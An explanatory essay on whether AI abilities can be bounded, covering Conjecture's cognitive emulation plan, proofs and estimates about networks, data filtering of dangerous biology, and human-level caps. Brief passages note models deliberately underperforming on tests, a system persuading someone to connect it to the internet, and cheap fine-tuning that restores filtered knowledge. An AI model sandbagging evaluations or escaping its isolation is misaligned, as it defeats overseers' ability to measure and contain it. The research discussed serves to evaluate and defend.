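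The reader's argument is strongest for a system that keeps learning. If engineers freeze the parts and fix the number of attempts, they can measure error rates and calculate some combined results, as in the programming example. But Conjecture's design includes a system that keeps building new modules and using them for harder, more complex work, so a bound that holds for the current library may not hold after modules are added.

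The limit Leahy describes has a similar gap. He said a CoEm system should work like a thousand human-level minds rather than one mind a thousand times smarter, and should be unable to invent anything that the mathematician John von Neumann couldn't have invented. But earlier in the same interview, he said that a thousand sociopaths with von Neumann's intelligence could probably destroy the world, or at least start a third world war. He would answer that a CoEm system has no goals of its own and acts only on a person's instructions. The system's safety then depends partly on that person's choices and the rules they work under.

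The limits might also be easy to remove. Leahy said in another interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023), that he expected someone could make a CoEm system superhuman just by changing some variables, and that its safety case would then fail. In the programming example, the limit of 60 attempts is a single number, which anyone with a copy of the code can change to 60,000.

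### Would anyone use it?

Developers would have to accept slower progress in return for a bound on the system's abilities. One commenter on Conjecture's post guessed that the work would take 10 to 15 years and that ordinary machine learning would become catastrophically dangerous in about five. The commenter also guessed that finishing in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and put Conjecture's resources at a handful of people and perhaps a few million dollars. Another reader replied that a late start need not prevent success, because a second team joined the race to sequence the human genome years after the first, used a different method, and finished at about the same time.

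The genome comparison doesn't help much here, because the second team was free to use the fastest method it could find, while a CoEm developer deliberately gives up the fastest known method. Progress in learned systems has also sped up since 2023, as Epoch AI's index shows.

Leahy doesn't expect the approach to win if developers compete without restrictions, and he wants governments to slow the others. In *All of Connor Leahy's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, he favours banning training runs above a certain amount of computation. He also writes that cognitive emulation (CoEm) is a plan for "bounding ourselves below" AI that matches or exceeds people in general. If the law kept everyone below that level, a CoEm developer would no longer have to compete with unlimited systems.

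Jeremy Gillen, replying to Leahy, thinks this is a bad place to rely on government because the boundary between understandable and opaque systems is fuzzy and companies have a huge incentive to choose ability over clarity. A cap on computation avoids the fuzzy boundary but gives developers no reason to prefer an understandable design below the cap. A commenter on the original post suggested a simpler legal standard, that AI may not do anything you couldn't pay an employee to do. Enforcing this standard would require a reliable upper bound on what a system can do, which Conjecture had hoped to provide.

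Another reader asked why Conjecture would keep its methods secret if they were meant for controlling AI. Leahy's interviews suggest that the reason is concern about what others could do with them. He told Clearer Thinking that breaking such a system's safety guarantees will often make it stronger, and that he would want it under the kind of security that nation states use. If a design is clear enough for its builders to find and set every limit, a thief could find and remove those limits too. And if Conjecture worked out how a language model does some piece of reasoning in order to replace it with a cleaner part, a competitor could use the same knowledge to build a better model.

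But secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to check the bound. Outside evaluators could work inside the company under an agreement, as METR's staff did at Anthropic in 2026. They would need permission to attack the system, for instance by raising its limits and connecting its parts in ways the builders had not planned. They would also need permission to publish what they found. A company that feared theft might well refuse, given how much of METR's evidence Anthropic kept from publication.

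## What would it take to show that a system cannot do something?

A single success refutes the claim that a system cannot do something. Failures are weaker evidence, because the claim has to hold for every prompt, tool, amount of computation and kind of further training it covers, and testers try only a few of these.

### What 300 failures show

Suppose testers ask a model 300 times to find a certain kind of flaw in a program, and it fails every time. If its true chance of success were 1 per cent per attempt, a run of failures that long would have a probability of

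0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

If a system fails all 300 independent trials of a task, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, n failures in a row put the rate below 3/n at that confidence level, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million failures. But a low rate may be enough for an attacker. At 0.3 per cent, which 300 failures can't exclude, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

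The result also holds only for the kind of attempt the testers made. If they drew their prompts at random from a large collection, they estimated the average success rate over that collection, which can be close to zero even if a few prompts always work. If one prompt in 1,000 always works, 300 random draws will miss all such prompts 74 per cent of the time. The result also doesn't cover what the model could do with a tool it didn't have in the test, or after extra training.

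Extra training after pretraining can make a model much more capable. OpenAI's o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 14 points higher on Epoch AI's index, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 12 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also at equal loss. The best open models were gaining about 13 points a year on that index, so each difference equals about a year of ordinary progress. A ceiling based on tests of the earlier models would have greatly underestimated what such pretraining could support.

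Those gains took a large company's post-training, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that a much smaller effort can bring out hidden knowledge. The researchers used a technique called circuit breaking to scramble a model's processing of dangerous biology, and its scores on a biology test fell. A little further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid the safeguard. The low scores had shown only that the model wasn't using knowledge it still had. A model may also deliberately perform worse on a test than it could.

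### Proofs about a very small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used proofs instead of tests. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to run them all. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

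Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but this becomes infeasible as inputs get longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4699 prompts of 1,000 tokens. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, which requires some knowledge of how the network works.

Gross and colleagues found that their networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is 50, 45, 45 and 45, the 50 gets over 99 per cent of the attention. If the other three numbers are 49s, the 50 gets only 53 per cent, which is still more than the 47 per cent the 49s get together.

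Because the output is a weighted mixture of copied numbers, a network that correctly handles every simpler version of an input must also handle the original correctly. The proof therefore only has to check these simpler versions, which contain at most three distinct values: the largest number, the last number and one other. Gross and colleagues shortened the proof further by grouping the simpler inputs and assuming the worst case for each group.

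| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10^14 | at least 99.9% |
| Check inputs with up to three distinct values | 3.4 × 10^7 | at least 95.3% |
| Group those inputs and assume the worst | 2.1 × 10^6 | at least 70.2% |

The shortest of these proofs takes about one 70-millionth of the work but guarantees much less. Understanding the network better can recover some of that loss. The 70.2 per cent guarantee relies on the fact that some quantities inside the network hardly vary. A proof of about the same length that doesn't use this fact guarantees only 34.9 per cent.

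These proofs give a lower bound on accuracy, whereas a safety case needs an upper bound on ability. The same method could provide one, because it works with any exactly defined score, and proving that a model fails at least a certain share of the time also limits how often it can succeed. But the guarantee applies only to the average, so a lower bound of 95.3 per cent allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs. An upper bound on average success would likewise leave room for some prompts that work, any one of which would be enough for an attacker.

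It is also hard to extend the method to larger networks. When researchers describe each layer approximately, they have to allow for the worst way in which the errors could combine. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a rule for how the allowance grows from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. For example, if K = 2 and every layer adds a new error of 0.01, the bound on the total error is about 10 after ten layers and about 10,000 after twenty. The real errors may mostly cancel, but nobody can rely on that in a proof without explaining why.

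Earlier researchers wrote a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to generate one automatically from a simplified description of a network, and reports a test on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The resulting bounds are informative for single layers of one type, but for the whole model they are too loose to rule anything out. The largest open models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 30,000 times as many as the model tested.

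Formal verifiers, programs that calculate the most a network's output can change over a whole range of inputs, have a similar problem. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applied one to the simplified stand-in networks that researchers use to identify which concepts a language model is using. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the apparent topic from growing a pathogen to workplace culture. A substitution like this proves that the reading can change at least that much, but only a verifier can show that it can't change more.

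For GPT-2, a 2019 language model, only two or three of the 20 strongest concepts were guaranteed to survive a change of wording, even after Ladner and Althoff retrained the stand-in to make it more reliable. They also had to examine each layer separately because verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model.

### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives up certainty to avoid compounding worst-case assumptions. Its approach goes back to Christiano, Neyman and Xu's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which describes "heuristic arguments". A heuristic argument estimates the result of a computation by treating its parts as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them.

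The Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims to estimate from a model's parameters how often the model would do something catastrophic, even if no tester has ever seen it happen. Its researchers never assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones, since a model could behave well in every test and badly elsewhere. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this approach with the share of whole numbers below 2^30 that have an even number of prime factors. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers did, a pollster would estimate 52 per cent for the whole range. ARC's researchers would start from 50 per cent and correct only for the numbers they had checked, which are too few out of a billion to move the estimate noticeably.

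In its *ARC progress update* (2025), the centre set a more concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling does. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reached it for untrained networks with random parameters in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their algorithm doesn't run the network on any inputs. It starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates, for each layer, the neurons' average activity, how their activities vary together, and how far the pattern departs from a bell curve.

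For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. For networks with eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The results on rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that budget is nearly useless for events much rarer than 1 in 5,695, but the algorithm could estimate the probability of events a hundred times rarer, about 1 in 570,000, with an error below 30 per cent. By the 3/n rule, showing by sampling that an event is rarer than that would take about 1.7 million runs in which it never occurred.

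This algorithm does not track the structure that a network gains during training. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests collecting hints about that structure as training proceeds, but says that using such estimates to train frontier models is a long way off. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that, in small trained transformers, the more ordinary method of searching for inputs that trigger a rare output gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, though both beat plain sampling.

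In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director writes that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple mathematics problems, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. The director estimates a chance of about 10 per cent that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. Even if ARC succeeded, its estimates would apply only to a stated distribution of inputs, and an attacker can choose inputs that are very unlikely under that distribution.

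### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes approaches that share three components. A world model describes the system's surroundings and how its actions affect them, and a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

Suppose an AI system controls the valves of a chemical plant. The world model describes how pressure responds to the valves, and the specification requires the pressure to stay below a certain level. The verifier might show that the chance of exceeding that level in a year is less than one in a million. The engineers would then know the plant was safe without knowing what else the system could do. This guarantee limits the system's effects, while Conjecture wanted to limit its abilities.

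The main criticism is that the guarantee holds only to the extent that the world model is accurate. The model might leave out a technician who props a valve open. The proposal asks for a world model that includes every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. That may be possible for a chemical plant, but a model for a chatbot would have to cover what people do with the chatbot's answers. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued in a 1985 essay that every model leaves things out and that nobody could use one that didn't. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes the essay at length.

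The other obstacle to verifying frontier models is that existing verifiers can't even handle all of GPT-2. A more realistic plan might be to have a large model write a small control program and verify only the program. Engineers could then trust the program, but they would learn nothing about the limits of the model that wrote it.

### Undecidable programs and unpredictable systems

Some arguments, if correct, would make any useful bound impossible. One starts from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program will ever print a working cyberattack. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints such an attack. The new program prints the attack only if P stops, so the checker could also determine whether any given program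 stops, which Turing proved impossible.

But a developer doesn't need a checker that works on every program. As Rapaport points out, people can tell whether some programs will stop, and a designer can choose to build one of those. For example, a loop that allows at most 60 attempts always stops. A checker can also answer "don't know", and the developer can then decline to release the system. Turing's result doesn't apply even to a large language model if the length of its inputs is limited, because the number of possible inputs is then finite, but nobody can check 10^4699 prompts.

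Undecidability rules out a universal test that regulators could apply to any program. It is also an obstacle to showing what a system cannot do if the system can write and run new programs with no limit on time or memory, which is a reason to design systems with such limits.

Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient inspection of its code would reveal anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's parameters were like that, efficient study of the finished model would reveal nothing more either. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record new structure as it forms. Conjecture's plan to build systems from understood parts would also avoid the problem.

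In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue instead that a machine with human-level intelligence would have to emulate the human brain, that the brain is a complex system, and that nobody can predict complex systems mathematically well enough to build one. If they were right, every machine would already be capped below human intelligence. But their premise also casts doubt on any bound that engineers might try to set, because if nobody can predict complex systems, nobody can predict a large neural network that deals with people.

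Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". They survey today's mathematical methods and find none good enough, but this doesn't show that no method could be, and they have no proof comparable to Turing's. He also denies that a model must be perfect to be useful. A self-driving car can have some serious accidents as long as it has fewer than human drivers, and an AI system can reach the range of human ability without copying a brain. Landgrebe and Smith also thought it impossible to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation, which chatbots now do routinely.

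Rapaport's defence of imperfect models works better for building AI than for bounding it. A car that nearly always makes the right decision is useful, but an attacker can look for the exceptions to a bound that nearly always holds. Bounds on complex systems are still possible because they can be loose. Turbulence is one of Landgrebe and Smith's examples of a complex system. Nobody can predict exactly how turbulent water will swirl through a pipe, but an engineer can calculate the most water the pipe will carry. Engineers can similarly limit an AI system's attempts, tools and memory without predicting what it will do with them. Complexity is a stronger objection to guarantees that need an accurate model of people and institutions.

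The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge is often credited with the point that nobody can foresee the moves of a smarter player. If you could predict every move of a better chess player, you could play just as well yourself. So designers can't list everything that a system smarter than them might try.

But the better player still has to follow the rules. A lone king can't checkmate anyone, however brilliant the player. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer, so a player who has one of the drawn positions and follows the computed moves can't lose to anyone. These limits come from the rules and the pieces on the board, so we can establish them without predicting what the opponent will think of. Vinge's point does rule out safety cases that only list foreseen attacks. It is also more serious outside chess, where nobody knows all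 the rules. For example, a system with no internet connection might persuade somebody to give it one.

### Keeping one subject out of the training data

Developers who can't prove a limit can still try to prevent a model from learning a particular subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their stronger filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of all training documents. A weaker version passed some of the flagged documents to a second program, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used in training.

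They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. On the standard multiple-choice test of the missing knowledge, always picking the longest of four answers scores 46 per cent, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. To correct for this, O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge and common sense were as good as those of the unfiltered models.

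To see how long the gap would last, the researchers trained the models further on up to 305 million tokens of the forbidden material, about 0.06 per cent of the amount of text used in the original training. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within several hundred. Further training on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

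Circuit breaking is one of several unlearning methods, which try to remove an ability from a finished model. They tend to fail because the ability usually remains in the model. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that found fine-tuning mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can do, so a little more training brings the ability back. By contrast, a model whose training data was filtered to exclude a subject has to learn it from the beginning.

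Filtering can also be more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead of whole documents, because a harmless document can contain a few revealing words. GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English text. Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge out of their models, as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects, while preserving related biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of only about 30.

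On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Filtering affected larger models more, and it was ten times as resistant to further training as a leading unlearning method. These results are encouraging for frontier developers, although their models are far larger than any Rathi and Radford trained.

The protection is cheap to remove in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take about $50 of computing time, assuming the attacker already has suitable training text. The paper's own experiments used models that predict protein sequences, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and left viral proteins out of the training data.

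As these models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. Training on the missing viral sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even for the largest model. Larger models cost more to restore, and on one group of viruses, a model 20 times larger took at least 30 times as much computation. These figures cover only the attacks that researchers have tried, and a more skilful attacker might need less money or computation.

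An attacker may be able to supply the missing facts in the prompt instead of training the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well, like the unfiltered one, because they could still read and reason about facts they had not learned. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail this test too, but an attack that combined further training with the missing facts in the prompt defeated all the defences.

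Filtering protects a model better when a company keeps the parameters secret than when anyone can download them, because the company can prevent outsiders from training the model and can restrict what it looks up. Researchers are also looking for safeguards that are harder to undo. One method collects knowledge of a dangerous subject in a small set of parameters during training, and the developer deletes those parameters before release. *DETER* (2026) investigates whether developers can use the text they would otherwise filter out to make a model harder to train on that subject.

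Filtering training data works best for an ability that depends on specialised facts. It is probably less effective against an ability such as breaking into computers, which relies largely on the programming and reasoning skills that developers want their models to have. Developers also have to decide which subjects to filter out before training begins, so filtering cannot protect against an ability that nobody has thought of.

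## Is there a human-level range for a system to stay within?

Filtering training data limits a system's abilities one subject at a time. Conjecture hoped for a broader limit that would keep all of a system's abilities within a human-like range. To build such a system, engineers would first have to decide which people to compare it with, on which tasks, and with what tools.

### Above and below people at the same time

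AI systems are already ahead of the best people on some research problems in mathematics and physics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question about which optimisation problems are too hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's model announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that its new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

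AI systems still fail at a lot of ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3 per cent of projects, according to Anthropic. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5 per cent.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Graded against the employee standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's ability index. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor,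 so whether a model counts as human-level depends on which worker it is compared with.

AI systems tend to do better on benchmarks than on real work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons: benchmark designers often compare models with earlier AI instead of with people, they choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the tests.

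Abilities are also uneven across technical fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software engineering index. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering but only 164 overall, against 166 for GPT-6 Astra. A cap of 165 on the overall index would have ruled out GPT-6 Astra but allowed Fable 5.1, which scored higher in software engineering. No score on this scale marks a human level, because Epoch AI set the scale using the scores of two AI models.

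In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most of the mental work people do.

A usable human-level cap would have to be a list of limits, each naming an ability, a test and the people who serve as the comparison. A cap that barred a system from beating the best person at anything would rule out even a pocket calculator. Released models already exceed some of the limits a developer might want to set. The developer could leave mathematics off the list as mostly harmless, but would surely have to include breaking into computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has the maximum score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Once a model gets full marks, the test can't measure how much better it could do.

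### The human ceiling moves

Even for a single skill, the human range is enormous. Chess ratings run from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for top professionals, according to Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Under the standard Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should win this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess player rated 1100 should score about one point in 3,000 games against a player rated 2500. Both are people, so a system capped at "human level" could be as weak as the first or as strong as the second. For dangerous abilities such as persuasion, the top of the human range matters most, and nobody knows where it is.

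The top of the range also changes with people's tools. A commenter on Conjecture's post gave the example of arithmetic, which people did badly until they had positional numerals, in which a digit's value depends on its place. To multiply 347 by 28, a schoolchild works out 347 × 8 = 2,776 and 347 × 20 = 6,940, then adds them to get 9,716. This method doesn't work with the Roman numerals CCCXLVII and XXVIII because their symbols don't line up by place. Positional numerals made people much better at arithmetic without any change in their brains.

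Leahy made a similar point on Clearer Thinking, saying he thinks a massive amount of human thinking happens outside the brain, in tools, social networks and institutions. People can hold only about seven things in short-term memory, and they have to write down longer calculations. He took this as a reason for optimism about his design.

A human-level cap is harder to define if much of human ability comes from tools and institutions. A person with a notebook can do more than a person without one, and a person with a chess program can beat the world champion. Limiting a system to human-like reasoning therefore wouldn't limit what it can do with better tools. If the comparison includes people who use the latest AI, the cap rises with every new model and stops working as a limit.

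An organisation can also do things that no individual can, such as designing and manufacturing a modern processor. A cap at the level of one person would rule out much of the work that developers want AI for, but raising it to the level of a large organisation would allow nearly everything that worries people about AI, since organisations have built nuclear weapons.

### Copies and speed

A system that is no better than a person at any single task can still achieve more than any person if it runs fast or in many copies. Leahy gave Clearer Thinking the example of a thousand von Neumanns who each reason ten times as fast as a human.

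Suppose a project would take one person ten years, at 1,920 working hours a year. Nine years' worth of the work can be split among any number of workers. The remaining year's worth has to be done in order, because each step needs the result of the one before.

| Workers | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| One person | 10 years |
| 1,000 people | 1 year and 3 days |
| One copy at ten times human speed | 1 year |
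| 1,000 copies at ten times human speed | 37 days |
| The same copies, working day and night | 8 days |

Working faster can shorten the part that has to happen in order, which adding workers can't do. No number of people working normal hours could finish in less than a year, even though one person would be able to do every step of the eight-day project.

Real projects would gain less than this. They often have to wait for experiments, deliveries or other people's decisions, which faster thinking doesn't speed up. Copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes, so they are worse at catching each other's errors than 1,000 different people would be.

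Still, Anthropic already sells a mode in which Fable 5.2 produces text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. In testing, the model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form a computer can check. Mathematicians can do this kind of work too, but much more slowly.

Limiting speed and copies would also limit the system's usefulness. Another commenter on Conjecture's post pointed out that a single human-level system running at human speed offers an employer little that hiring a person wouldn't. A thousand of them running a thousand times faster would be a different system, with its own safety problems. Conjecture wanted its systems to vastly accelerate research, so it would need to allow more than one person's worth of work and show that the total was still safe.

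### Can an imitator outdo the people it imitates?

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that pretraining on text people wrote wouldn't keep language models near human level, because predicting what a person will write can be harder than writing it.

Suppose a web page lists numbers followed by their prime factors. The writer can choose 101 and 103, multiply them, and write "10,403, 101, 103". A model that predicts text from left to right is given 10,403 first and has to factorise it to predict the rest. If the primes are several hundred digits long, the writer can still multiply them easily, but no publicly known method could factorise the product in practice.

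Yudkowsky also gave less artificial examples. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment turned out, which the researchers may not have been able to predict. A writer may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. Having to predict human mistakes doesn't limit the model to human ability, just as an actress who knows you well enough to guess which mistakes you'll make can play you convincingly without being as error-prone as you are.

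According to a long reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, prediction has no human ceiling, as that essay claims, but the rest of its argument is wrong. The difficulty of a task doesn't show how well anyone will learn to do it. Trying to predict lottery numbers, for example, tells us little about a person's intelligence. Human brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will report, a task that is just as unlimited. A model with limited computation will concentrate on predictions that are worth the effort. The easiest way to predict a systematic human error is often to reproduce the thinking behind it.

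Yudkowsky answered that the post was only meant to refute the claim that a system can't get smarter than the people whose text it imitates. Both sides reject that claim, so they agree that the training task doesn't guarantee a cap. Experiments are needed to find out whether imitators actually outdo their sources.

### What happened in chess

Chess is a convenient test because ratings put people and programs on a common scale. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of neural networks that predict human moves. Each network was trained on games by players in one narrow rating band, with the bands spanning 1100 to 1900. Its predictions were less accurate for players whose ratings were further from its band.

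Maia's developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, nevertheless found that each version plays above the level of the players it learned from (*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*). They compare the weakest version to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this effect with three networks called ChessFormer. Each was trained to continue written records of chess games, using only games between players below a maximum rating. The networks were given neither a board nor the rules. They then played 300 games each against a standard chess program at three strengths.

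| Network | Ratings of the players it imitated | Rating it reached |
|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1000 | Up to 1000 | About 1500 |
| ChessFormer 1300 | Up to 1300 | About 1500 |
| ChessFormer 1500 | Up to 1500 | No higher than its best players |
| Maia 1100 | About 1100 | 1510 |
| Maia 1900 | About 1900 | 1751 |

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 per cent of the available points in their games. The first ChessFormer would therefore beat the best players it had learned from by a wide margin.

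The Maia ratings in the table are snapshots from rapid games on Lichess, the chess site where the bots play. The 1100 version was rated about 400 points above the players it imitated, while the 1900 version was rated about 150 points below its players. These results depend on the opponents and the time limit. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues estimated the strongest Maia's rating at 2138 in faster games against players rated about 2500.

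### Averaging out mistakes

The ChessFormer networks beat the human players whose games they were trained on only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move as often as it predicts a person would. Near 0, it nearly always plays the move to which it gives the highest probability.

Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in some position, and the rest divide evenly among six bad ones. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator also plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. Near 0, it plays the best move every time, because only 10 per cent of players choose each bad move. But if 45 per cent of players make the same mistake and 40 per cent find the best move, the low-temperature imitator makes that mistake every time. Lowering the temperature therefore removes mistakes that differ from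 player to player, but reinforces a shared mistake if it is more common than the best move.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator can't beat its best source at a temperature of 1 if every source is equally likely to supply the data for any given position, because its results are then an average of theirs. In tests of ChessFormer 1000, lowering the temperature to near 0 raised the share of moves that matched a strong program's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where the better move made a large difference.

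The researchers suggest that ChessFormer 1500 didn't improve on its sources because its data was less varied. Random mistakes may explain why a 1000-rated player is weaker than a 1500-rated player, but they don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. The games became less varied as the rating limit rose, although the researchers could measure this only in common positions.

Another possible explanation is that a network of this size, playing without looking ahead, can't get far past 1500 whoever it imitates. The Maia networks' ratings are also close together. *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, a Lichess user's experiment with about 20,000 puzzles, rated the 1100, 1500 and 1900 versions at 1336, 1362 and 1363 when only complete solutions counted. If the network sets the limit, a larger one might do better with the same data, so the players' rating isn't a reliable cap under either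 explanation.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the averaging effect outside chess. They created a fictional world and simulated experts on it. Each expert knew only 20 per cent of the facts and got the rest wrong at random. A language model that learned from 100 of these experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. The effect should be weaker with real people, because non-experts often share misconceptions.

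Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways for an imitator to outdo every source. If lawyers write most of the text about law and cryptographers most of the text about codes, a model can learn each subject from the people who know it. It can also combine facts when no single source knew all of them. If one writer mentions who founded a company and another mentions where that person was born, a model might work out where the company's founder was born. Imitation has already given large language models knowledge of more subjects than any person has.

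Zhang, Zhu and colleagues stress that an imitator's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert. But a model that makes fewer mistakes than anyone it learned from can still be far more capable than an ordinary person.

### Adding search and rewards

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues have the best evidence that engineers can keep a system at a chosen human level. Their chess program, Allie, learned from 91 million games by players of all strengths, labelled with each player's rating, so it can try to play like someone with a particular rating. Using imitation alone, Allie matched weaker players well but performed at only 2136 against opponents rated about 2500.

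They then let Allie look ahead, examining more continuations in positions where it predicted a person would think longer. With an average of 50 simulated continuations per move, it performed at a rating of 2528 against the same group. In games with more than 2,000 people, its strength differed from its opponents' by 49 rating points on average, and by at most 95 in any rating group. A player with a 49-point advantage would be expected to win about 57 per cent of the available game points.

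That is a narrow range, and it supports Conjecture's hope that a system can work somewhat like a person and stay near human level. But this result required a skill with an agreed measure, thousands of test games, and the right amount of search. The researchers found the range by testing and had no proof that Allie would stay in it. Programs such as AlphaZero examine tens of thousands to millions of positions before each move, and imitation would not stop someone from giving Allie more search too.

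Reinforcement learning makes a system's behaviour depend even less on human behaviour. A chess network rewarded for winning becomes more likely to play a winning move that no person would play, whereas training it to imitate people would make that move less likely, because it would be a wrong prediction. AlphaZero learned from such rewards, with no human games to imitate.

Post-training applies the same principle to language models when it rewards correct proofs or working programs. A proof that passes the check earns the reward even if it doesn't resemble anything a mathematician has written. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's abilities to large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed. But the models that solve open problems have had both kinds of training, so any human-level limit that imitation might impose no longer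 applies to them.

### The argument from familiarity

Conjecture argues for a human-like range because we have a great deal of experience with how people fail, so a system that fails in human ways should be easier to plan for than one that fails unpredictably. This argument doesn't depend on people being especially good or safe, and Conjecture denies in a footnote that they are "inherently aligned".

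Our institutions also assume human limits. For example, a planning office may have to read every objection to a new building, which is practical because people rarely write more than a few. A program that wrote a million different objections in an afternoon would bring the office to a halt without breaking any rule. Conjecture argues that existing laws would work for AI only if it stayed within the limits that lawmakers took for granted.

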